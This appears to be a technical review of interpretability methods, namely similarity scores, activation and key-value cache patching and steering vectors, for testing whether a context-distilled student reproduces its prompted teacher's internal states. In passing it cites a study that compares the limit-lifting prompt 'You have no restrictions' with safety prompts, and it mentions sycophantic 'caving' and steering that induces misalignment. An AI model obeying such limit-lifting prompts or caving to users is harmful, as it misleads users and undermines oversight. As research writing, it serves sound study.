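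Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the reason exactly for a network with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1 ,$$

so one can transform the hidden states $W_1x$ by $Q$ and undo the transformation in the next layer. The outputs stay the same for every input. If $Q$ is a rotation, CKA is unaffected, but other choices can change it drastically. Suppose two runs contain the same two uncorrelated features, but one feature has $M$ times the variance of the other in the first run and the reverse holds in the second. CKA is then $2M/(M^2+1)$, the formula that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses to show that it can approach zero. At $M=10$ it is already down to 0.20, though a linear layer could read both features from either run.

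The hidden activations of a nonlinear network can similarly change without changing the labels it gives. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

A low score is thus weak evidence that two networks compute different functions. But this conclusion rests on constructions, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find them. A context-distilled student starts as a copy of the base model, and small changes to its weights are unlikely to rescale a feature in one layer and reverse the rescaling in the next when doing so brings no benefit. Braun and colleagues also prove that, in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to random noise in the weights all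 have the same similarities between inputs. If training favours robust solutions, two networks that compute the same function should have higher similarity scores than the constructions suggest.

A scaled error well above zero shows that the student's states differ from the teacher's, and by more than seed variation if the second student's results agree. It does not show whether the difference matters to later layers. Training adapters only in the early layers would make low scores easier to interpret, because the later layers would have the same weights in both runs and could not compensate for a changed state. But the teacher's later layers would still have access to the prompt.

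Networks with high similarity scores can still produce different outputs. In Braun and colleagues' networks, changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed can change the outputs but leaves the hidden states identical. If a student's shifts match the teacher's closely in a middle layer, and clearly better than the baselines do, we can conclude that the student reaches nearly the same state there on those inputs, but its later layers might process that state differently. A high CKA supports only the weaker conclusion that the two runs arrange the inputs in a similar way. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) adds that CKA does not identify which features they share.

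### Layer profiles

Researchers often plot a score for every layer to find which layers changed most, but the plot doesn't show whether those layers cause the new behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that change most in fine-tuning also matter most for the task. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured change using the KL divergence between each head's attention weights before and after training, and the CKA between the two models' hidden states.

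The researchers used edge attribution patching to measure importance. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. They masked the informative words in each input, then used gradients to estimate how much the resulting change along each edge would affect the model's preference for the correct answer. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges. Replacing the activity on these edges with activity from the masked input lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges, so the estimates identified important connections.

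CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak, but they give no correlation coefficient.

Usama and Chang's results seem to suggest the opposite. In prompted models, they took the five layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their activations with those from the unprompted run, then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. On ten coding questions, replacing the low-CKA layers changed the amount of code in the answer more than replacing the high-CKA layers did in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, the changes were above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

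The two studies measured different kinds of importance. Usama and Chang's result partly follows from their method, because replacing a state with a nearly identical one can't have much effect. Li, Sen and colleagues measured which connections the fine-tuned model needs for the whole task, and a layer can be essential even if fine-tuning didn't change it. For example, a layer that detects negation may be as necessary for classifying reviews before fine-tuning as after it.

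A profile also doesn't show the direction of a change. Usama and Chang found that safety prompts and the instruction "You have no restrictions" had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997, and inferred that the two use near-identical computational pathways. But by their approximation, CKA depends on the square of a small change, so pushing every state the opposite way would lower CKA by the same amount. The two prompts could therefore have opposite effects in the same layers.

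The choice of layers to compare can also change the profile. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a CKA of 0.31 between DistilGPT-2's last layer and the GPT-2 layer of the same number, but 0.79 between the two models' last layers. A context-distilled student has as many layers as its teacher, but it might not write the "French" variable until layer 12 when the teacher has it by layer 8. Comparing layers of the same number would then show a gap from layer 8 to layer 11, even if both models used the variable the same way from layer 12 onwards.

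## Swapping activations between the prompted and distilled runs

A similarity score compares hidden states, but it doesn't show how later layers use them. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one run into another and measuring the change in output. If the student has learned to produce its teacher's internal "French" signal, copying that signal into a different run should still lead to a French answer.

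No published experiment appears to swap activations between a context-distilled student and its own teacher. The closest experiments swap activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model, or between runs of the same model with different prompts.

### How a swap works

A swap copies a hidden state from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. Both runs use the same question and partial answer.

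1. Run the donor and save its hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the recipient normally and record its output.
3. Run the recipient again, and at the chosen layer replace its state on the matching token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new output.

If only one of the inputs has a prompt, researchers have to match tokens by content rather than position. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) studies how learned vectors placed before the input change a model's judgments of syllogisms. With $m$ such vectors, it pairs token $i$ of the ordinary run with token $i+m$ of the run that includes the vectors.

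A common measure of the output is the log-probability margin between two answers, here the teacher's first word and the base model's:

$$M = \log p(\text{“Pour”}) - \log p(\text{“Trees”}).$$

Recovery is the share of the gap between the base model and the teacher that the swap closes:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{teacher}} - M_{\text{base}}}.$$

| Run | Probability of "Pour" | Probability of "Trees" | Margin |
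|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 | 0.50 | −3.91 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Base with the teacher's state at one layer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

In this example $R = 5.01/8.41 \approx 0.60$. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1. It becomes unstable when the teacher and base model nearly agree, because the denominator is then close to zero. Such questions are best left out.

The margin can look normal even when the output is broken. If the patched model gave "Pour" a probability of 0.03, "Trees" 0.01, and the rest to nonsense, the margin would still be 1.10. Researchers should therefore also report the total probability of the two answers. Measures that ignore the sign of a change have a similar weakness. Usama and Chang, for example, scored their swaps by the absolute change in how much code the answer contained, so a swap that ruined the answer could score as well as one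 that restored the unprompted answer.

Response length can distort margins measured over whole responses. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log-probability margin between responses that people had preferred and rejected, over 80 pairs. The effect was largest in the middle layers, at about 160 nats in layer 9, and a patch that kept only four principal components of the tuned states had an equally large effect. But the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so any damage to the model's predictions lowers it more for long responses. If the rejected responses were longer on average, some of the effect could be due to this damage.

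### Four swaps

With a base model, a teacher and a student, four swaps bear on whether the teacher and student share internal states.

| Donor | Recipient | What the swap tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Base | whether the original later layers can produce the prompted answer from the teacher's state, without the prompt |
| Student | Base | whether the original later layers can produce it from the student's state, without the student's later weights |
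| Teacher | Student | whether the student's later layers can use the teacher's state |
| Student | Teacher | whether the teacher's later layers can use the student's state, with the prompt still available |

Swaps into the base model are the easiest to interpret. The base model answers in English, so if it switches to French, the inserted state must have caused the switch.

Swaps between the teacher and student are harder to interpret because both already answer in French. Copying the teacher's state into the student changes the student's state by $\Delta^{\text{prompt}} - \Delta^{\text{train}}$. If the two shifts are equal, the swap changes nothing and the answer stays French. But the answer might also stay French because the student's later weights produce French whatever state they receive. To check, researchers can insert the base model's state at the same place. If the student still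 answers in French, then its French answer with the teacher's state is very weak evidence that the shifts match.

A prompted recipient has a similar problem, since its later layers can attend to "in French" again and restore what the swap removed. Inserting the base model's state into the teacher shows how much they restore. A more sensitive test of the student would use a donor with a different prompt, such as "answer in German". If the French student switches to German, its later layers must be taking the language from the inserted state.

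Whether later layers still need the prompt depends on which layer is patched. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B system prompts that differed in one token, such as "good student" and "bad student". They selected multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. In the first feed-forward block, patching the persona token alone had nearly the same effect as patching every token. The effect of patching that token faded quickly in later blocks, but patching attention layers 9 to 11 of 16 had a strong effect. So information about the persona seems to start on the prompt's own token and reach the rest of the text around the middle of the network.

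If a system prompt for French works in the same way, a swap on the question's tokens at layer 3 would transfer almost nothing, because the prompt's effect would not have reached those tokens yet. By the middle layers, much of that effect may have arrived. In one group of cases in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, copying ordinary states into every shared token at one layer of the run with the learned vectors removed 92% of the vectors' effect. Later layers could still attend to the learned vectors, but this restored little of the effect. Copying states only at the last token before the answer removed much less.

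Very late swaps are uninformative for a different reason. Copying the final hidden state on the last token almost automatically gives the recipient the donor's output, for the same reason that equal outputs nearly guarantee equal final states. It is more useful to measure how early a swap starts to transfer the donor's output.

### Swapping heads and subspaces

Patching between a model and its fine-tuned version goes back to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). They studied entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes (the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q) and then has to say what a given box contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time.

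Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task at full accuracy with every other head's output replaced by its average. The heads find the position of the relevant box in the text and pass it to the last token, where the last group of heads uses it to fetch the object's name. The same 72 heads reproduced 89% of Goat's accuracy and 88% of FLoat's, while random sets of heads had about zero accuracy. The researchers then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into the original. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the name raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models.

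This is encouraging for swaps between a student and its base model because it shows that the original weights can use a fine-tuned model's activations. But the fetching heads come last in the chain and their output nearly contains the answer, so the patch shows only that the improvement has reached them, and it could have begun earlier. Patching the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially. Also, Goat and FLoat learned from arithmetic rather than from a prompted teacher, and they improved an ability Llama-7B already had.

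A swap can also be limited to a few directions in the hidden state. If $P$ projects onto those directions, the patched state is

$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}).$$

The recipient keeps its own values in all other directions. This lets researchers test a specific hypothesis about which part of the state matters, and the hypothesis can fail even when there is good evidence for it.

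*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" partly by representing numbers as positions on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9% and made the circles sharper. An adapter trained only to sharpen the circles, with no loss term for the answers, reached 73.3%. These results suggest, but don't establish, that the sharper circles caused the improvement.

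But when Todd and colleagues copied the circle coordinates from a fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. A random subspace of the same size did equally little. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training had changed the expected directions, but most of the benefit came through others. (Those 16 directions come from the difference itself, so they may partly contain the answer that the fine-tuned model has already computed.)

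A student trained to match hidden states could match its teacher along a known "French" direction and answer in French, even though the match contributes almost nothing to the answer. The next section covers a related experiment, adding a prompt's average shift to a model.

### Sufficient states and necessary states

A state is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it produces the behaviour, and necessary if replacing it removes the behaviour. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested for both sufficiency and necessity by swapping the key-value cache between base models and their fine-tuned versions. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through attention, so swapping the cache separates changes in how the model reads the question from changes in how it writes the answer.

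One of their twelve tasks closely resembles the French example. The researchers fine-tuned models on 3,000 instructions with German responses to make them answer English requests in German. They then gave the original Qwen2.5-7B the fine-tuned model's cache for every input token except the last. It answered in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the fine-tuning learning rate. So the changes fine-tuning made to how the model processes the question were mostly enough to produce German answers.

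How much the fine-tuned model needed its own cache to produce German depended on how it was trained. With low-rank adapters and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, German disappeared when the base model's cache was substituted. German remained in 64% of responses at $10^{-4}$ and in 86% at $2\cdot10^{-4}$. At these higher rates, the changed weights could produce German during generation without the fine-tuned model's cache.

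The result was more extreme after full fine-tuning at a high learning rate. The fine-tuned model still answered in German 97% of the time when given the base model's cache, but its own cache made the base model answer in German only 21% of the time. Models that show the same behavior can therefore rely on different internal mechanisms, and the learning rate can determine which one they use.

In a prompted teacher, the prompt affects the answer only through the cached keys and values. A student trained at a low learning rate seems closer to its teacher in this respect than one trained at a high rate. But Loos and Eberle trained on fixed German responses and didn't compare the fine-tuned caches with those of a prompted model.

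Transfer also depended on the behaviour. Refusing harmless requests and answering in lower case mostly transferred with the cache, but extracting data into a fixed format required the fine-tuned weights to be active while the model wrote. With the fine-tuned cache, the base model got none of these extractions right, either at the default learning rate or at one ten times higher.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned model's cache could make the base model reason step by step despite an instruction not to, but the fine-tuned model also kept this habit when given the base model's cache. When either of two routes is enough to produce a behavior, replacing one changes little, so a researcher who tested only whether the cache was necessary would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. Individual heads can be redundant in the same way. If two heads each write enough of the French signal, the answer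 stays in French when either one is replaced, and only replacing both shows that they matter.

### Where a behaviour takes effect and where training stored it

Activation patching can succeed at a component that training barely changed, because the component passes on a signal from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces either a component's activations or its weights to distinguish this case from one where training changed the component itself. The paper compares base and instruction-tuned Llama models on the same inputs, which contain instructions such as writing everything in capital letters.

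Their score first takes the direction that distinguishes inputs with the instruction from inputs without it, measured in the tuned model at a middle or late layer. If $F$ is the similarity of a model's state to that direction, the effect of moving one component's weights $c$ into the base model is the average of

$$\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

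This is the recovery formula with an internal signal in place of a log-probability margin. The researchers use the same formula for activations.

For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation swaps mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps identified individual feed-forward units in the early layers. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early units recovered much more. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training stored the behaviour mainly in the early units and that the middle-layer heads collect and forward signals from those units.

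The comparison may understate what training stored in the heads. Heads in these models can share keys and values, so the researchers swapped only each head's query and output weights. The comparison therefore would not detect any change to the key or value matrices.

The teacher's behaviour comes from its prompt and the student's from its weights, but both could use the same middle heads to collect the signal. Activation swaps can test this by copying those heads' outputs from each model into the base model. A weight swap can show which of the student's changed components feed those heads, but there is no equivalent test for the teacher.

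### Hybrid runs with effects of their own

A patched run combines states and weights that never occur together in normal use, so its output may reflect the combination itself, as Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread*. The study compared the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B with versions fine-tuned on example dialogues. The models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study measured their performance with $d'$, which is zero when the model can't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

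Fine-tuning made both models worse at judging textbook summaries. Laubrock exchanged states between the base and fine-tuned versions at layer 16, either on the tokens of the summary or on those of the question that followed it. These are the results for Apertus:

| Recipient | No exchange | Other model's states on the summary | Other model's states on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 |
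| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 |

Patching the question's states transferred the difference in both directions, while patching the summary's states had almost no effect. But the base model with fine-tuned states scored −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model. This gives a recovery score of about 1.8, although the patch can't have transferred 180% of what fine-tuning changed.

Joining whole blocks of layers gave even stranger results. When Laubrock put the first fine-tuned layer of Apertus under the remaining 31 base layers, the hybrid scored +0.73, better than either original. A hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom scored −0.50 and gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.39, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one.

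To check whether such hybrids are simply broken, Laubrock had them judge factual statements, a task that fine-tuning had barely changed. The hybrids stayed within 0.02 of the original models' range for Apertus and within 0.08 for OLMo 2. However, the models were good at the factual task and near chance on the summaries, where small disturbances can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that a better control would be another task near chance that fine-tuning had left alone.

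Replacing the summary's states at layer 16 had little effect because the question's tokens had already drawn on the recipient's own version of the summary. Between layers 2 and 12, inserting the fine-tuned model's summary states into the Apertus base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference. A failed swap at one layer therefore doesn't show that the state was irrelevant, even if swapping other tokens' states at that layer works. In OLMo 2, the summary's states had no such effect at any layer.

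Loos and Eberle found that most patched models wrote about as coherently as the originals. But when models fine-tuned to convert sentences into a formal notation used the base model's cache throughout, even for tokens they had just written, 17% to 41% of their answers fell into repetitive loops. Those answers are poor evidence that the models needed their own cache to do the conversion, because the mismatched cache may have disrupted their other abilities too.

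Swapping activations between prompts can cause the same problem even when the weights are unchanged. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the persona of a terse nurse, then replaced some or all layers of its key-value cache with those from the persona of an anxious programming student. They used a single question and ten samples per condition. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced many of the student's typical expressions in reasonably varied text. Replacing every layer produced more of them, but also repetitions such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced none, even though the cached values in those layers were then very similar to the student's.

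### Controls for the donor

The student persona's cache also contained words already written in that persona, so the model might have copied them when writing as the nurse. To rule this out as the whole explanation, Sun, Lu and colleagues ran both personas on the same words. The swap still moved the hidden state at layer 28 towards the student persona. This control cannot show a change in the writing, though, because the words are fixed. Teacher forcing would have the same benefit and limitation in a swap between a distilled student and its teacher, although researchers could still measure next-token probabilities.

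Even with identical text, a donor's state can contain the answer instead of the rule that leads to it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) includes good controls for this. The task was to continue patterns of arbitrary words in which either the first word repeats (ABA) or the second does (ABB). The donor had ten examples in its prompt and the recipient had none, so this swaps activations from a prompted run into an unprompted one. Wessel patched two groups of attention heads on the last token: induction heads, which determine which position in the pattern to repeat, and retrieval heads, which fetch the word in that position.

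The table gives the accuracy of the recipients on the ABA rule.

| Heads copied from the donor | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| The same number of random heads | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Induction heads | 31.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Induction heads, donor with different words | 23.0% | 38.5% | 1.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 17.5% | 48.0% | 15.5% |
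| Induction and retrieval heads | 56.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

Swapping in activations from random heads had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from simply disturbing the model. The donor with different words had the same rule but couldn't supply the right answer. Its induction heads still worked as well as the matching donor's in Llama and nearly as well in Gemma, which is good evidence that these heads carry the rule. In Qwen, the induction heads had too little effect on this rule to test this. Donors with opposite rules also led the same recipient prompt to opposite answers.

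These controls would be easy to apply to the French example. Researchers could take the teacher's state from a question about Norway and insert it into the base model's run on the question about leaves. If the model then answers in French, the state contains something about the language. If it answers in French only when the state comes from the same question, the state may just contain the word "Pour".

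A swap should also have no effect where it isn't supposed to. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patches in the last token's state from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly. To pass, the patch must raise the margin for the correct answer by more than 1 nat where the constraint applies, and change it by no more than 1 nat where the constraint has been removed. If a student was trained to answer in French only when the user asks about nature, a comparable test would include questions about other subjects.

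The teacher and student can both give successful swaps even if their internal states differ. Suppose the later layers favour French according to the sum of two coordinates, one that represents "the answer is in French" and one that directly raises the probability of French words. If the prompt shift is $(1,0)$ and the training shift is $(0,1)$, copying either full state into the base model gives a recovery of 1, although the cosine between the shifts is zero. Swapping only the first coordinate gives full recovery with the teacher's state and none with the student's. But researchers would have to know which coordinate to swap, and the circles in the month task were a reasonable guess but the wrong one.

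## Prompt-difference vectors as a test of a common direction

To swap only part of a hidden state, researchers have to guess which directions matter, and a prompt-difference vector is an obvious candidate. If the prompt "answer in French" shifts every hidden state in roughly the same direction, a student could reproduce most of the prompt's effect by learning one vector. Researchers disagree about whether prompts work this simply and, if they do, whether the student would learn the same vector in training.

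### Building the vector

The prompt-difference vector at layer $\ell$ is the average prompt shift, and training has a matching average:

$$v^{\text{prompt}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\Delta^{\text{prompt}}_{\ell,t}\big], \qquad v^{\text{train}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\Delta^{\text{train}}_{\ell,t}\big].$$

Studies differ in which tokens they use to compute the vector. Blank and colleagues, who studied student models that acquire a preference for cats from number sequences, mostly used the marker that opens the model's reply. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vector from a fine-tuned model and its base, averaging over the tokens of each prompt and then over prompts.

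Studies also differ in the baseline they subtract. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built vectors for personality traits such as sycophancy by contrasting five instructions that elicit a trait with five that elicit its opposite. Such a vector mixes the effects of both sets of instructions. For example, the vector from "answer in German" to "answer in French" would point partly away from German, and a student distilled from the French prompt would not need to reproduce that part.

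With the vector in hand, there are three tests of whether training learned the same direction:

1. Compare it with the average training shift, usually by cosine.
2. Add it to the base model's hidden states, as $h + \alpha v$, and see whether the prompted behaviour appears. At $\alpha = 1$ the push has the same size as the prompt's average effect.
3. Remove it from the student and see whether the distilled behaviour disappears.

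For the third test, let $\hat v$ be the vector scaled to length one. The student's state becomes

$$h' = h_{\text{student}} - \hat v\,\hat v^\top (h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

which resets the student to the base model's value along $\hat v$ and leaves every other direction alone. If the training shift on some token has cosine $c$ with the vector, the reset removes a fraction $c^2$ of its squared length. At a cosine of 0.7 that is about half.

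### The three tests on the cat-loving students

Blank and colleagues ran versions of all three tests on students that had learned from a prompted teacher's outputs. The cosine between the two average shifts rose during training. But all the vectors came from prompts about number sequences, so they might have resembled each other whatever the trait. To check this, the researchers subtracted the average over all traits from each teacher vector and each student vector. The cosine was still high for matching pairs and typically near zero for mismatched ones. This is good evidence that the students learned something specific to their own teacher's prompt.

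In the second test, adding half of the cat vector to the base model at the reply marker, in every layer, lowered its loss on the teacher's number sequences from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the fall that the prompt itself produced. Students also acquired the preference when trained on sequences from a base model steered with the vector instead of a prompt. Removing the vector from the prompted teacher almost entirely prevented students from acquiring the preference.

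They repeated this with 16 animals. Students never learned the four animals whose vectors had no effect when added to the base model, and across all 16, the vector's effect and how much students learned had a correlation of 0.75. So this kind of learning seems to work only for prompts that a single vector approximates well.

In the removal tests, Blank and colleagues removed the student's average shift from the student and the prompt's vector from the teacher. Removing the prompt's vector from the student would be a more direct test of a common direction. They also tuned the layers and strengths separately for each experiment. For instance, they added the prompt's vector at three times its natural size to generate Qwen's training data.

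In a further experiment, a vector replaced the prompt, so the teacher's shift was constant by construction. The students learned the vector every time, even when it was random, but their behaviour changed only when the vector had a clear meaning in the model.

A short calculation suggests why output training can find a direction that the loss never mentions. Suppose the teacher's state is $h+v$ and the student's is $h+u$, with both changes small. Then

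$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 (v-u)^\top G\,(v-u),$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction, and $x^\top G x$ is never negative. At the start $u=0$, so the steepest way to reduce the loss is along $Gv$. Since $v^\top G v \ge 0$, this step never points away from $v$. It may not point very close to it, though. If $v=(1, 0.1)$ and the outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the second coordinate, the step is proportional to $(1, 10)$, and its cosine with $v$ is only 0.20. The outputs therefore teach the student the parts of the prompt shift that affect them, and little about the rest.

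The optimiser also has to turn this pressure on the state into weight changes. Blank and colleagues traced the failure of plain gradient descent to a small share of adapter parameters whose very large gradients masked the signal along $v$.

### Similar directions with different effects

A high cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares a training shift with a prompt shift in the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The paper studies "caving", in which a model switches to a wrong answer because the user hints at it. The training shift came from ordinary fine-tuning on assistant conversations, and the prompt shift came from putting eight unrelated turns of dialogue before the question. Both make the base model cave more often in chat format.

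They took the average shifts on questions without hints, then added each one to the base model at the last token before the answer.

| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector | Caving |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% |
| Random direction | not reported | 17–18% |
| Fine-tuning, multiple-choice questions | 1 | 87–88% |
| Eight dialogue turns in the prompt | 0.64–0.72 | 53–62% |
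| Fine-tuning, other kinds of prompt | 0.68–0.70 | 28% |

The last two vectors are about equally similar to the first, but one causes roughly twice as much caving as the other. Gupta and colleagues write that the cosine alone "tells us little". The effect depends on whether later layers respond to the part the two vectors share.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar case. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different sets of questions for the same kind of hint had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, far above chance, yet steering had no effect on the model's behaviour.

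### A prompt pushes harder on some tokens than others

The average may also be a poor description of the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting itself as a form of steering, in which the model chooses what to add to each token. They define the prompt's effect in two ways:

- The accumulated effect at a layer is the prompt shift.
- The local effect is what one layer contributes. To measure it, they feed the prompted run's states from the previous layer into the layer, but swap the states of the steering prompt's tokens for those of an unsteered run.

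The accumulated effect reduces to one constant vector if the prompt moves every token in the same direction and by the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte consider the first assumption plausible for many traits, since there is a lot of evidence that models represent concepts as directions. The second is clearly wrong in their data. With a sycophancy prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, the shift was close to zero on some tokens and large on others, and it tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic. Some layers contributed almost nothing, except on the first few tokens of the question.

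When a prompt shifts some tokens more than others, a student can match the average shift exactly and still fit the individual tokens poorly. Suppose a prompt moves four tokens along one direction by 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a student moves each of them by 1. The two average shifts are identical, so their cosine is 1. But over the four tokens the student's error is $\sqrt{1+1+1+9} \approx 3.5$, compared with a total prompt shift of 4. The scaled error $r$ is therefore 0.87, only slightly better than the value of 1 for an untrained student.

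Heyman and Vandeputte then replaced the second assumption with a weaker one, that the token's state $h$ determines how strongly the prompt shifts it. Their method adds $\alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v$, where $\lambda(h) = \max(0,\, w^\top h + b)$ and $w$, $b$ and $v$ are trained to reproduce the prompted activations. They compared it with constant vectors on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting the strength of each vector until the responses were as coherent as the prompted model's. The table gives the trait scores out of 100.

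| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fitted constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Fitted vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fitted constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Fitted vectors with varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

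The averaged difference, the usual way to build a steering vector, did worst in every model. Letting the strength vary helped a lot at one layer but little when the method changed every layer.

Formatting instructions were harder to reproduce with a vector. Gemma-2-9B followed them 11% of the time with neither the prompt nor a vector, 13% with a fitted constant vector at one layer, 66% with a vector of varying strength and 86% with the prompt. For several types of instruction, even the varying vector barely reduced the distance to the prompted activations, so the first assumption probably fails for them as well. An instruction such as "answer in one short sentence" may not be close to a single direction, even though a style such as sycophancy may be.

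Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompted activations, using the same scaled error as $r$ but with the steering shift in place of the training shift. As a baseline, they used the error between two differently worded prompts for the same trait. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the varying vectors came closer to the prompted activations than a reworded prompt did.

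Surprisingly, adding a single constant vector raised the error above 1 at the layer where it was added, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. An error above 1 means the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered states were. Adding constant vectors at every layer also led to low errors in the end. The later layers seem to redistribute a uniform change to roughly the tokens that the prompt would have changed.

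A student could match its teacher in late layers for the same reason. If training added a constant vector at layer 10, the states at layer 25 might look much like the teacher's, even though a quite different change produced them. A fair comparison should therefore include the layers where each change enters as well as those where its effects have settled.

### An edited state that the model computes with

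Adding a vector to a model's activations can change its answer either by putting the model in a state that later layers use as they normally would, or by just pushing the output towards the desired words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a task that separates the two.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves through eight possible states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The task had two versions, with different rules for updating the hidden bit.

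The researchers then edited the model's memory of the current state. At layer 12, on the token that records the hidden bit, they added the average difference between states with one value of the bit and states with the other, restricted to 16 directions. They left the written token unchanged. If the model only read the text, or if the edit only favoured a particular answer, the next step would not be the one the rules give for the edited state.

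It did follow them in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in unrelated directions. Two further controls support this reading:

- Changing the next move while keeping the edit changed the predicted state as the rules require. The correct prediction was more common than the one for the other move by 57 and 68 percentage points.
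- The researchers also inserted a state from another sequence in which the following hidden bit had been different. Under the first set of rules, the model applied the current move 80% of the time and reproduced the other sequence's continuation 20% of the time.

The result held in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement. Shih and colleagues call the edited directions a register because later computation reads the value and updates it. In Qwen, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect under the first set of rules, and blocking four connections removed 69% under the second.

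This is a strong positive example for vectors built from averages, since the edit was a difference of averages. But Shih and colleagues knew what the variable was, where the model wrote it and what should happen next, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for an instruction like "answer in French".

They also steered the same model with a function vector, a widely used kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads. It produced the desired next state in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the register edit. Comparing the answers alone would have shown little difference between the two edits, but their median cosine was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the register's directions.

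### Steering at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues next asked whether function vectors recreate the state that a prompt naturally produces. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, with the outputs either matched correctly to their inputs or shuffled. The task was putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B.

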